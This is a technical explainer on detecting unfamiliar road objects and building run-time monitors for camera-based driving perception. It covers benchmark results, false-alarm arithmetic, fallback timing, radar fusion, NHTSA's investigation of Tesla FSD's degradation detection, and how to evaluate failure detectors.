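A single score per frame suits fog or a dirty lens, which alter most of the image, but it may hardly change for an object that covers few pixels. With the 1000-pixel focal length used earlier, a mattress 2 metres wide and 0.25 metres high, lying across the lane 27.7 metres away, covers about 72 by 9 pixels, or 0.03% of a 1920 by 1080 frame.

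Segmentation networks make it possible to score how unfamiliar each pixel is, which also shows where the unfamiliar object is. Object detectors don't cover the whole image in this way. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that ordinary training teaches a detector to treat every unlabelled object as background. An unknown object therefore often gets no box, and most earlier methods only judge boxes that the detector has already produced, so they can't flag that object.

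To solve this, they trained the detector on an extra class called "out-of-distribution". They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, such as household items and animals, and used an image generator to paint them into street scenes. The generator sometimes painted another car or nothing at all, so a second detector checked each attempt, corrected the bounding box and removed the failures. The main training set had 10,702 images with 15,604 artificial outliers.

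The table compares the result with those of an ordinary detector and VOS, an earlier method that creates artificial outliers in feature space. For the ordinary detector, a box of any known class counts as finding the object.

| Test set | Unfamiliar objects | Ordinary detector: found / false boxes | VOS: found / false boxes | Painted outliers: found / false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 / 144 | 16 / 17 | 474 / 471 |
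| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 / 6,772 | 291 / 2,359 | 419 / 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 / 3,932 | 334 / 921 | 1,245 / 2,565 |

Training a detector on images with painted outliers greatly increased the number of obstacles it found on the road, while its average precision on familiar objects fell slightly, from 42.2% to 40.6%. But about half of its boxes were false on RoadObstacle, and about two-thirds or more were false on the other two test sets. On RoadAnomaly, it found fewer objects than the ordinary detector but drew far fewer false boxes. RoadAnomaly contains web photographs with unusual viewpoints and dense groups such as flocks of sheep, while the training images had at most three outliers each. Ilyas and colleagues found that accurate boxes and labels for the painted objects mattered more than the number or kind of objects.

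### Results on road scenes

Most published results score detection pixel by pixel. A common test set, also called RoadAnomaly, has only 60 photographs of things like animals, debris and abandoned tyres near vehicles. FPR95 here is the share of familiar pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Average precision (AP) summarises the share of flagged pixels that are unfamiliar, over all thresholds.

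*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) lists the results available in October 2025. The best result is from *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), and Nayal, Salloum and colleagues' own method is much weaker. A later method, from *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026), falls between the two. The table gives these results alongside those of some simpler methods.

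| Method on the 60 RoadAnomaly images | Trained with outliers? | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OoDDINO added to an existing method, RbA | Yes | 95.21% | 2.11% |
| RbA alone, as reported by Liu and colleagues | Yes | 85.42% | 6.92% |
| cDNP, nearest neighbours in feature space | No | 85.60% | 9.80% |
| Yan and Elger | No | 75.28% | 28.89% |
| Nayal and colleagues | No | 50.02% | 61.55% |
| Highest raw class score | No | 24.44% | 64.85% |
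| Highest softmax value | No | 20.59% | 68.44% |

If one threshold is used for the whole image, a low one flags too much background and a high one catches only fragments of an object. In OoDDINO, Liu and colleagues instead use a detector to draw boxes around possible anomalies, then apply one threshold inside the boxes and another outside. When they added an unmodified detector to another method and treated everything outside its boxes as normal, the results got worse, with FPR95 rising from 17.74% to 28.50%. With their changes to the detector and the adaptive thresholds, FPR95 fell to 4.78%.

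Nayal and colleagues' method groups each image's features into five clusters and flags a cluster if the highest class score is low for more than 30% of its pixels. It requires no further training and its result is poor, but the nearest-neighbour method cDNP also requires none and wrongly flags far fewer pixels, so the poor result doesn't show that extra training is necessary.

With 60 images, a few difficult scenes can change the result noticeably. Published AP figures for RbA also differ, with Nayal and colleagues reporting 90.28% and Liu and colleagues 85.42%. On AnomalyTrack, which has 100 images, adding OoDDINO to RbA reduced FPR95 from 11.6% to 7.7% but lowered AP from 90.9% to 85.6%. On ADE-OoD, which contains more varied scenes, RbA had the highest AP in the comparison but an FPR95 of 82.42%, against 39.20% for cDNP. The best method on one road benchmark may therefore perform poorly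 on other roads, or by a different measure on the same roads.

#### Looking for gaps in the road

Two methods from 2026 detect only obstacles on the road surface. Yan and Elger use a segmentation network that produces 100 candidate masks per image, one of which consistently covers the road. They fill in the outline of that mask and treat any gaps inside it as possible obstacles. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, then checks each gap against descriptions of the 19 known classes. If none fits well, the method labels the gap an anomaly.

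The method helps most with small obstacles. Compared with the method it builds on, it raised AP from 17.20% to 67.41% and lowered FPR95 from 35.72% to 11.20% on 100 images from LostAndFound. Results on RoadAnomaly barely changed. The right road mask is specific to one trained network, so engineers would have to find it again after retraining.

*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) uses SAM 2, a general segmentation model, to find the road. Each pixel's score is one minus the model's confidence that the pixel belongs to the road. Manhole covers and lane markings also get high scores, so the method compares the estimated depth of each flagged region with the depth of the surrounding road and discards regions that are level with it.

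The method achieved an AP of 51.3% and an FPR95 of 3.8% on the 412 images of RoadObstacle. On the 100 images of AnomalyTrack, where anomalies can appear anywhere in the scene, AP was only 14.6% and FPR95 was 69.7%. The method also assumes a typical forward-facing camera, because it directs SAM 2 with fixed points and a box over the lower 70% of the image. Removing the box reduced AP from 93% to 19% on one set of videos.

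This score doesn't really measure unfamiliarity. A pedestrian in the lane isn't road, so she should get a high score even though pedestrians are a known class. That could help with braking, since the score might reveal a person the detector missed.

### How often an alarm would be right

Every RoadAnomaly image contains something unfamiliar, but most frames on a real road don't. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and an OOD detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. At ten frames per second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour, of which an average of 3.6 are unfamiliar. The detector catches about 3.4 of these but also raises about 1,800 false alarms, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are correct.

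For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one familiar frame in 10,500. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because 99.8% of the alarms would still be false even if the detector caught every unfamiliar frame.

False alarms still far outnumber unfamiliar objects when we count events instead of frames. If each unfamiliar object stays in view for two seconds, it appears in 20 frames, so the car meets one about every 5.6 hours. If each false alarm lasts one second, the car gets 180 an hour, or about 1,000 for every unfamiliar object.

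A shadow or a patched road surface that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next, which limits how many false alarms can be removed by requiring five in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, this requirement would remove nearly all false alarms, leaving about one every 90 hours. But if a false alarm in one frame is followed by another with probability 0.8, about 740 frames an hour would still complete a run of five.

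The share of unfamiliar frames also varies. For a network trained on daytime images, nearly every frame after sunset may be unfamiliar. Most alarms would then be correct, but they would be almost continuous, so they would no longer help pick out the mattress.

#### Why pixel figures do not give a frame rate

OoDDINO's 2.11% can't replace the 5% in this calculation because it is a share of pixels. In a 1280 by 720 image, 2.11% is about 19,000 pixels. If the errors are spread evenly across the test set, every image contains a false alarm, but they could also be concentrated in two of the 60 images, with none in the rest. The false-alarm rate per frame on this test set could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

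The detection rate has the same problem. Suppose a test set contains a cow that covers 50,000 pixels and ten pieces of debris that cover 250 each. A method that finds the whole cow and none of the debris detects 95.2% of the unfamiliar pixels but only one of the eleven objects.

In video tests by Varghese and colleagues, a method that scored well on pixels did poorly at detecting whole obstacles. On the Street Obstacle Sequences, it wrongly flagged only 0.22% of normal pixels at the threshold that caught 95% of obstacle pixels (FPR95). When they grouped the flagged pixels into objects, the F1 score, which combines the share of obstacles found with the share of detections that are real, was only 2.93%. Most of the false objects were tiny fragments, and the method also flagged the car's own bonnet as an obstacle. Filtering out small fragments and regions level with the road raised the F1 score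 to 33.65% but left the pixel figures unchanged.

That filter discards every region smaller than 200 pixels, including small obstacles that are still far away. With a focal length of 1000 pixels, a box 30 centimetres wide and high covers only 117 pixels at 27.7 metres and doesn't reach 200 until the car is 21.2 metres away. The system must finish collecting its frames by 20.7 metres, so the box would pass the filter in one frame at most.

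FPR95 requires separate sets of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with a score for every input, so it doesn't apply to the detector of Ilyas and colleagues. A street scene contains both familiar and unfamiliar objects, and an object the detector misses has no score. Recall and the number of false boxes are more useful measures for this detector, especially if engineers also report false boxes per hour of ordinary driving.

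### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would not reliably detect a network's errors. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat "out-of-distribution" as if it meant "unsafe". A network may recognise a person in a carnival costume that appears in no training image, yet miss a person in an ordinary grey coat because of a gap in what it learned.

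Suppose a camera records 10,000 frames with a pedestrian and the network misses her in 1,000 of them, the 10% miss rate from the braking example. Only 100 of the frames are unfamiliar, and the network misses her in 30 of those, three times the overall rate. A perfect OOD detector would flag all 100 unfamiliar frames, including the 70 in which the network found her. It would give no warning of the other 970 misses, which happen in familiar frames.

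Hodge and colleagues cite tests of 20 out-of-distribution (OOD) detection algorithms on networks whose training labels contained errors. Many of the algorithms couldn't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that the network had misclassified. An alarm that also goes off for misclassified inputs may be more useful for braking, but it is harder to interpret, because an engineer can't tell whether the network needs new kinds of data or better training on the data it has.

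Another approach is to predict errors directly. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes monitors in which a second network learns from examples of the perception network's successes and failures. Some of these use a detector's internal features to locate objects it has probably missed. Other monitors check for contradictions, such as a pedestrian who appears in the left image of a stereo pair but not in the right, or who disappears between frames.

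These monitors can in principle catch the person in the grey coat, whom a familiarity score would overlook. But the second network needs examples of the detector failing, and it can also receive inputs unlike those examples. If they all come from clear days, its training data includes no failures in snow. A check for contradictions doesn't need such examples, but it gives no warning when the detector misses the pedestrian in both cameras and in every frame.

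## Acting on a low margin while driving

A warning that the network may be wrong protects the pedestrian only if the car responds in time. A run-time monitor checks the network during driving and issues this warning when the car should not rely on the network's output. The car's or driver's response, such as slowing down or taking over, is called the fallback.

### From a measure to an alarm

A monitor needs a signal that it can compute for every frame. Score margins and most out-of-distribution scores are fast enough, but a certificate that takes 100,000 network evaluations is not. The confidence of pedestrian boxes is a poor signal on its own, because an empty road and a missed pedestrian both produce no box. Signals that exist in every frame are safer, such as the share of pixels saturated by glare or the greatest distance at which the network detects lane markings.

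Suppose the signal runs from 0 to 1, averaging 0.2 in clear weather and 0.9 in dense fog, with an alarm at 0.6. Single frames are noisy, so the monitor smooths the signal. One common method updates a running value s with each new reading x:

s_new = a·x + (1 − a)·s_old.

Lowering a removes more noise but delays the alarm. The table shows the delay when the signal jumps from 0.2 to 0.9, at ten frames per second and 50 km/h.

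| Weight a of the new reading | Noise left after smoothing | Frames until the alarm | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 2 | 2.8 m |
| 0.2 | 33% | 4 | 5.6 m |
| 0.1 | 23% | 9 | 12.5 m |

The noise figures assume that errors in successive frames are independent. Smoothing removes much less of a disturbance that lasts across frames, such as the shadow of a bridge.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms are acceptable for the fallback it triggers. Engineers can run the monitor on, say, 1,000 hours of recorded driving in good conditions. If they accept one false alarm every ten hours, they choose the lowest threshold that gives no more than 100 alarms in the recording. They then check how early the alarm comes in recordings of fog and glare. If it comes too late, they need a better signal or a milder fallback, since drivers will accept a slight reduction in speed far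 more often than an emergency stop. A monitor can therefore have several thresholds, with a low one for slowing down and a high one for stopping.

The alarm should also end at a lower value than the one that started it, perhaps 0.4 instead of 0.6, and only after the signal has stayed below that lower value for a second or two. Otherwise, a signal hovering around 0.6 would make the car brake and accelerate repeatedly.

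### How long each response takes

Suppose fog prevents the camera from reliably detecting pedestrians more than 10 metres away. At 50 km/h, the car covers 13.9 metres while it collects five frames and waits for the brakes to take hold, so it would hit a person who becomes visible at 10 metres before it began to slow.

One remedy is to reduce speed until the stopping distance fits within the detection distance. With the same delays, one second in total, and braking at 7 m/s², a car that can detect people D metres away can travel at no more than

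v = √(49 + 14D) − 7

metres per second. That gives 40 km/h for a detection distance of 20 metres, 24 km/h for 10 metres and 14 km/h for 5 metres. On a wet road the limits are lower.

Slowing down also takes time, so the next table compares fallbacks from the moment the view deteriorates, again starting at 50 km/h. It assumes the monitor needs 0.4 seconds to raise the alarm and the brakes take hold 0.5 seconds later. The car brakes at 3 m/s², because a hard stop at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind. A driver who takes over brakes at 7 m/s². The driver's response times are assumptions, and real ones vary widely.

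| Fallback | Time to complete | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a radar that is already running | 0.5 s | 7 m |
| Slow to 24 km/h | 3.3 s | 37 m |
| Stop in the lane | 5.5 s | 45 m |
| Driver takes over 3 s after the alarm and stops | 5.4 s | 61 m |
| Driver takes over 8 s after the alarm and stops | 10.4 s | 130 m |

Switching sensors is by far the quickest response, but it helps only if the other sensor can detect a pedestrian on its own. In the other rows, the car covers most of the distance too fast for what its camera can detect.

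A monitor that assesses the road ahead can avoid much of this exposure. If a fog bank comes into view 60 metres ahead and the monitor detects it in the time given in the table, the car slows to 24 km/h with 23 metres left before the fog. A monitor that measures only the present view raises the alarm once the car is already in the fog. Glare can appear suddenly when the car turns a corner, but the car could predict it from the time, its heading and the position of the sun.

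Stopping removes the danger to the pedestrian ahead, but a stationary car in a fog bank is an obstacle for drivers who can't see it. Pulling over to the roadside requires the perception that the car has just lost. It therefore makes sense to slow down first, and to stop only if the detection distance keeps falling or the car can't find a safe speed for that distance.

#### Handing over to the driver

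Handing over to the driver is the slowest fallback in the table because the car keeps its speed until the driver reacts. If the car instead begins braking gently after the alarm, it has slowed to about 23 km/h when the quicker driver takes over, and it has stopped before the slower driver takes over. Warning the driver therefore works better when the car also slows down.

In a Level 2 car, the warning should be a reminder, because the driver should already be watching the road. Digital Trends (2026) explains that drivers often aren't, because people become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving smoothly, an effect researchers call automation complacency. The article's main example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and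 hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged, but they had not confirmed that it was active.

Since 2024, Tesla has used a cabin camera as its main check that the driver is watching the road. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers are likely to wear sunglasses in low sun, so the monitoring may fail in the same conditions that blind the cameras facing the road.

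This matters more if the camera replaces other checks. In *Article 39*, a page about the European exemptions it wants for FSD, Tesla asks for permission not to prompt drivers to put their hands on the wheel, provided that the car can monitor them visually. A hand on the wheel may shorten the time a driver needs to steer, though it doesn't prove that the driver is paying attention.

The driver also depends on light. A sun visor and a different viewpoint may help the driver cope with glare that overwhelms a camera, but dense fog hides a pedestrian from both driver and camera.

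### A second sensor

A monitor that uses only the camera has the same difficulty. It can detect glare fairly easily by counting saturated pixels. A thin, even haze is harder to detect because the image may look like an ordinary overcast day. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* claims that Tesla's system also sometimes fails to detect condensation between the lens and its cover. The article, from a news site critical of Tesla, gives no figures for how often this happens.

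Comparing the outputs of several camera networks offers limited protection, as the stop-sign tests by Vassilev and colleagues showed. A sensor that fails for different reasons than cameras do is a better check.

Radar emits radio waves and measures the distance and relative speed of objects from the echoes. Fog and glare barely affect it, and a tilted camera doesn't distort its distances. But its picture is coarse, and a pedestrian reflects much less than a car. The echo from someone standing still can also be hard to separate from the echoes of guardrails and manhole covers. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. It shows shapes in finer detail than radar and works in the dark, but dense fog and dust scatter its light, as they do the light reaching a camera.

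How the car combines two sensors matters as much as which ones it has. Suppose the camera system misses 1% of pedestrians and the radar 5%, and each causes one false emergency stop per 1,000 hours. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False stops per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports a pedestrian | 0.05% | 2 |
| Brake only if both do | 6% | Almost none |

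The weakest assumption is again that the camera and radar miss people independently. Both may have difficulty detecting a child beside a parked van, for example. If the radar misses 20% of the people whom the camera misses, the first rule misses 0.2% of people, four times as many as it would if the misses were independent.

When the radar shows something in the lane and the camera doesn't, a monitor can slow the car first and brake hard only if the evidence strengthens. This reduces the harm from a false radar echo but still gives the car a warning that doesn't come from the camera.

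#### The case for cameras alone

Tesla chose to remove radar from its system. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two arguments by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. He argued that the cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the only route to a general solution.

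Adding radar to a camera can make a particular system less accurate. Suppose the camera's estimate of a pedestrian's distance has a typical error of 1 metre and the radar's, because of confused echoes, an error of 4 metres. A system that gives both equal weight has an error of √(1² + 4²)/2 = 2.1 metres, about twice that of the camera alone. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared error reduces the error to 0.97 metres, slightly better than the camera. If fog then raises the camera's error to 10 metres, the best combination has an error of 3.7 metres and puts about 86% of the weight on the radar.

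Radar therefore needn't make the estimate worse, but the monitor has to detect when the camera has deteriorated so that the system can choose the weights. Musk's argument is also weaker against a radar that only raises an alarm, because it concerns merging two measurements into one, although false alarms would still be a drawback.

People also crash in fog, so the comparison with humans supports only the claim that images contain enough information to drive in conditions where people can drive safely. It doesn't show that a car's camera handles glare as well as an eye does, or that the network can detect when the car should slow down.

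Jalopnik asks why a carmaker would give up a sensor that perceives what people can't, and says that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. This understates the effect of dense fog on lidar. The case for radar is strong, especially for detecting vehicles ahead, which reflect radio waves well. Pedestrians are harder for radar to detect, so a manufacturer would have to measure how many more of them a car detects with a particular radar, and how many false stops the radar adds.

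### Predicting the chance of staying safe

In some newer, end-to-end driving systems, a single network turns images into steering and braking commands without producing a list of objects to compare with radar data. A monitor for such a system can't check for a missing pedestrian box, but it can estimate whether the car is about to enter a dangerous situation.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) predicts the probability of staying safe directly from recent camera images. An autoencoder compresses each image, a second network forecasts how the compressed images will change over the next frames, and a third converts the forecast into a probability that the system will meet a stated safety condition. Mao and colleagues use held-out runs to calibrate this probability and bound how far it may differ from the observed frequency of safe outcomes.

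Mao and colleagues compared this chain of networks with a single network that goes straight from images to a probability. The chain did better over long periods, but its forecasts drift, and after many steps they no longer resemble the data from which the last network learned to judge safety. They reduced this problem by adapting that network to the forecasts, without new labels. They tested the method on three benchmark control tasks, so its performance on a street with pedestrians is unknown.

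If the fallback is to brake, the forecast has to cover at least the time braking takes. In the earlier calculation, slowing to 24 km/h took 3.3 seconds, or 33 frames. If the monitor predicts a 97% chance of remaining safe over that period and the calibration error is at most two percentage points, at least 95% of similar situations should end safely. An engineer can compare the resulting failure rate of at most 5% with the permitted rate, but can't do this with an energy score or a nearest-neighbour distance.

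To learn the probability, the network needs examples that end in failure, and for pedestrians those have to come mainly from simulation. The probability is also specific to the driving system that produced the examples, so a software update to that system requires a new calibration. Like any camera-based monitor, the network can't detect a person hidden by glare, but it may still learn that this kind of glare often precedes a failure, which would be enough to slow the car.

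### The investigation of Tesla's camera monitor

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether a monitor of this general kind works in customers' cars. On 17 October 2024, it opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with FSD. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes that happened after a car with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian.

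NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and reports nine crashes, one fatal. The agency also planned to analyse six more incidents that might be related.

NHTSA also changed its description of the problem. In 2024 it described a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 it was focused on the failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

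#### What the regulator reports

FSD relies only on cameras. Tesla began to remove radar in mid-2021, and NHTSA says Tesla developed the degradation detection system as part of that change. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where the system did not detect the conditions or alerted the driver too late. In each of these further crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

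A late alert can leave a driver too little time to slow down much. For example, a driver travelling at 100 km/h who is warned two seconds before impact is 56 metres from the obstacle. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to begin braking at 7 m/s², the car still hits it at about 86 km/h. NHTSA has not published the actual intervals.

NHTSA's statements about individual crashes are its account of the evidence so far, and its conclusion about the system is weaker. It writes only that the crash data "raise concerns" about whether the original system, or Tesla's newer version of it, recognises poor visibility and warns drivers properly. This is not a finding of a defect, and NHTSA's later letter to Tesla still refers to an "alleged defect". In its report on the upgrade, Electrek goes further than the agency by saying that NHTSA "found" that the system fails to warn drivers.

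The fatal crash took place on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on that crash in June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. "Affected" could mean only that the warning would have come earlier, even if the crash still happened. NHTSA doesn't explain why the other six crashes were not included. In March 2026 it also didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

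Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a failure rate, because many of those cars may seldom use FSD and nobody outside Tesla knows how many times the monitor warned a driver in time. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

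#### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests, including several for the quantities needed for a time budget. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests.

| Subject | What NHTSA wants from Tesla | Due |
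|---|---|---|
| Timing | Seconds from an obscured view to recognition, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to alert, and from alert to disengagement | 12 August |
| Range | Greatest distances for detecting and for classifying objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | 12 August |
| Validation | Size of the datasets, number of fog, glare and dust examples, counts of correct and false alarms and of misses, and thresholds | 12 August |
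| Change of alert in 2024 | Reasons for changing the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing its chime | 12 August |
| Current and past alerts | Triggers, confidence thresholds and whether drivers can suppress them | 23 September |
| False braking | Changes since April 2023 to reduce it, and their effect on missed conditions | 23 September |
| Photon counting | Technical description, versions and test results | 23 September |

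The timing and range requests belong together because neither figure alone shows when the monitor has to act. If a car running FSD needs 60 metres to stop at a given speed but detects a stationary vehicle only 40 metres away in fog, the monitor has to act before the car enters the fog.

NHTSA's request about false braking concerns the same threshold. If Tesla raised that threshold to avoid needless slowing, the monitor may have started to miss more cases of real fog. NHTSA asks for the counts before deciding whether that happened.

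The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions the car can't clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside that definition, since wipers and headlights can deal with them. The letter counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, so handing control back to the driver just before a collision doesn't exclude the crash.

The letter lists two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". We can't tell from the names whether Tesla uses confidence scores, an out-of-distribution measure, a classifier trained on examples of fog, or something else. NHTSA separately asks for the software logic.

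NHTSA also requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency says the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek (2026) treats this as the most striking request in the letter. NHTSA has not published the document's contents, and the title alone isn't evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

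#### Tesla's position

Tesla's main technical answer is a capability it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the first stage, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that this breakthrough eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras.

The name suggests that the network receives readings closer to the sensor's raw output than an ordinary processed image. That could help because processing an image for viewing can discard fine differences in very bright and very dark areas. But such readings can't recover detail from a pixel that has already recorded as much light as it can. Fog and dust are a different problem because they weaken contrast before light reaches the lens. The claim, as NHTSA reports it, is about glare, so even if fully correct it wouldn't settle the rest of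 the investigation. NHTSA has asked which cars have the capability and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

Tesla's public statements about poor visibility are broader. NHTSA's letter quotes a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It also quotes Musk's reply that FSD "can operate in all conditions", to someone who had said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asks whether each of 15 such examples matches what the system can do, as designed and as tested. The answers matter for the handover because a driver who believes the car can handle a whiteout has less reason to prepare to take over in one. Tesla's website does say that drivers must actively supervise FSD and that it does not make the car autonomous.

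The public may see little of Tesla's evidence. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter of 9 March about data on eight incidents, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the marked material. It argued that release would cause substantial competitive harm by revealing how its software works, what data its cars record and how it investigates incidents. This argument doesn't address the safety concern, and outsiders can't check a claim about missed fog without the counts.

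A search found neither a published version of Tesla's replies to the July letter nor a decision by NHTSA. The latest official document it found was the August memo on deadlines. Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline also lists no outcome after the March upgrade. According to Electrek, NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027, and then either closes the case or presses for a recall.

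A recall could be a software update. Tesla used one in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its other driver-assistance system, did too little to prevent misuse. Digital Trends points out that a high completion rate for such an update shows only that the cars received it. In April 2024, after updated cars had crashed, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's update was adequate.

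## Testing whether the measures predict failure

Anyone who relies on a margin needs counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, which NHTSA requested from Tesla. A measure is useful for braking only if it tends to be low in frames where the network misses a pedestrian at a distance where a miss matters. Engineers can use labelled images to test whether a measure meets this condition, and it may not.

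### Ranking and risk–coverage curves

The simplest test ranks frames by the measure and checks whether the network's errors are concentrated at the low end. The usual summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen error has a lower margin than a randomly chosen correct answer. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

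Engineers plot a risk–coverage curve to see how the system performs at a particular threshold, which AUROC doesn't show. They accept only the frames whose margin exceeds the threshold, then record the share accepted (coverage) and the error rate among them (risk). They repeat this for many thresholds.

Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in two of ten frames. The energy score ranks one of these frames as the safest of the ten and the other as the least safe. The nearest-neighbour distance ranks them fifth and sixth. Both measures have an AUROC of 0.5, but their ROC curves differ.

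| Share of frames accepted | Risk with the energy score | Risk with the nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 60% | 17% | 33% |
| 90% | 11% | 22% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Researchers often reduce the curve to its area, the average risk over all levels of coverage. It is 0.30 for the energy score and 0.15 for the nearest-neighbour distance, because the error in first place raises the risk at every level. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that this gives high-confidence errors too much weight. It proposes counting accepted errors as a share of all frames, which gives the area

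AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2,

where a is the network's accuracy. Here both measures get 0.10.

Neither area is enough to choose a measure for a car. A car that rejects 60% of its frames can hardly drive, so the 90% coverage row matters most, and in that row the energy score has half the risk. Engineers should compare measures at the coverage the car needs.

A perfect ranking is a useful reference. Its risk stays at zero until coverage equals the network's accuracy, so a network with a 10% miss rate could reach 90% coverage without an error (*Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, 2023). The comparison must also use the same network throughout. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) warns that a group of networks can have a lower curve than a single network because it makes fewer errors, even if its confidence is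 no better at identifying them.

A confidence measure can rank frames well without being calibrated, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) treats calibration as a separate requirement. For example, a confidence that is always ten percentage points too high ranks frames just as well as a correct one.

### Why odd images are not enough

Many published tests measure how well a monitor separates unfamiliar images from ordinary ones, without counting the network's errors. But a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about an ordinary one, so *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) recommends judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions. Unfamiliar images still belong in the test, because a monitor may detect errors well in fog and badly under adversarial attack.

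In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder on simulated images of a sunny motorway and used it as a monitor. It perfectly separated those scenes from copies with added fog and from 488 city scenes, with an AUROC of 1 in both tests. But the experiment included no perception network, so these scores don't show whether a network would have made more errors on the flagged images. If a detector works well in light fog, an alarm there would slow the car unnecessarily.

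Their other experiment did include a network, which classified small photographs with 91.9% accuracy. The monitor used the network's highest softmax value. Half the test images came from a different dataset, and every answer on those images counted as an error, although some showed classes the network knew. The AUROC was 0.857. The monitor had to reject about 77% of all images to restore the original accuracy, whereas a perfect monitor would have rejected half. Some errors remained even among the images with the highest confidence.

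These results also depend on how the network was trained. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023), a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes a follow-up with three monitoring methods and four networks. The monitors improved as the networks became more accurate, but deteriorated quickly once a network began to memorise its training images, and eventually couldn't separate familiar images from random noise. An earlier thesis, *On Improving Validity of Deep Neural Networks in Safety Critical Applications* (Henriksson, 2020), also reports that small variations in the network could drastically change a monitor's performance. A team therefore has to repeat the test after every retraining.

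### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

A risk–coverage curve doesn't show what happens after the monitor rejects a frame. The car may slow down in time, stop too late or stop for no reason. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that include these consequences. Each situation gets a safety score S and a mission score M, which reflects the system's progress with its task. Averaged over the test set,

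safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(perfect perception) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor).

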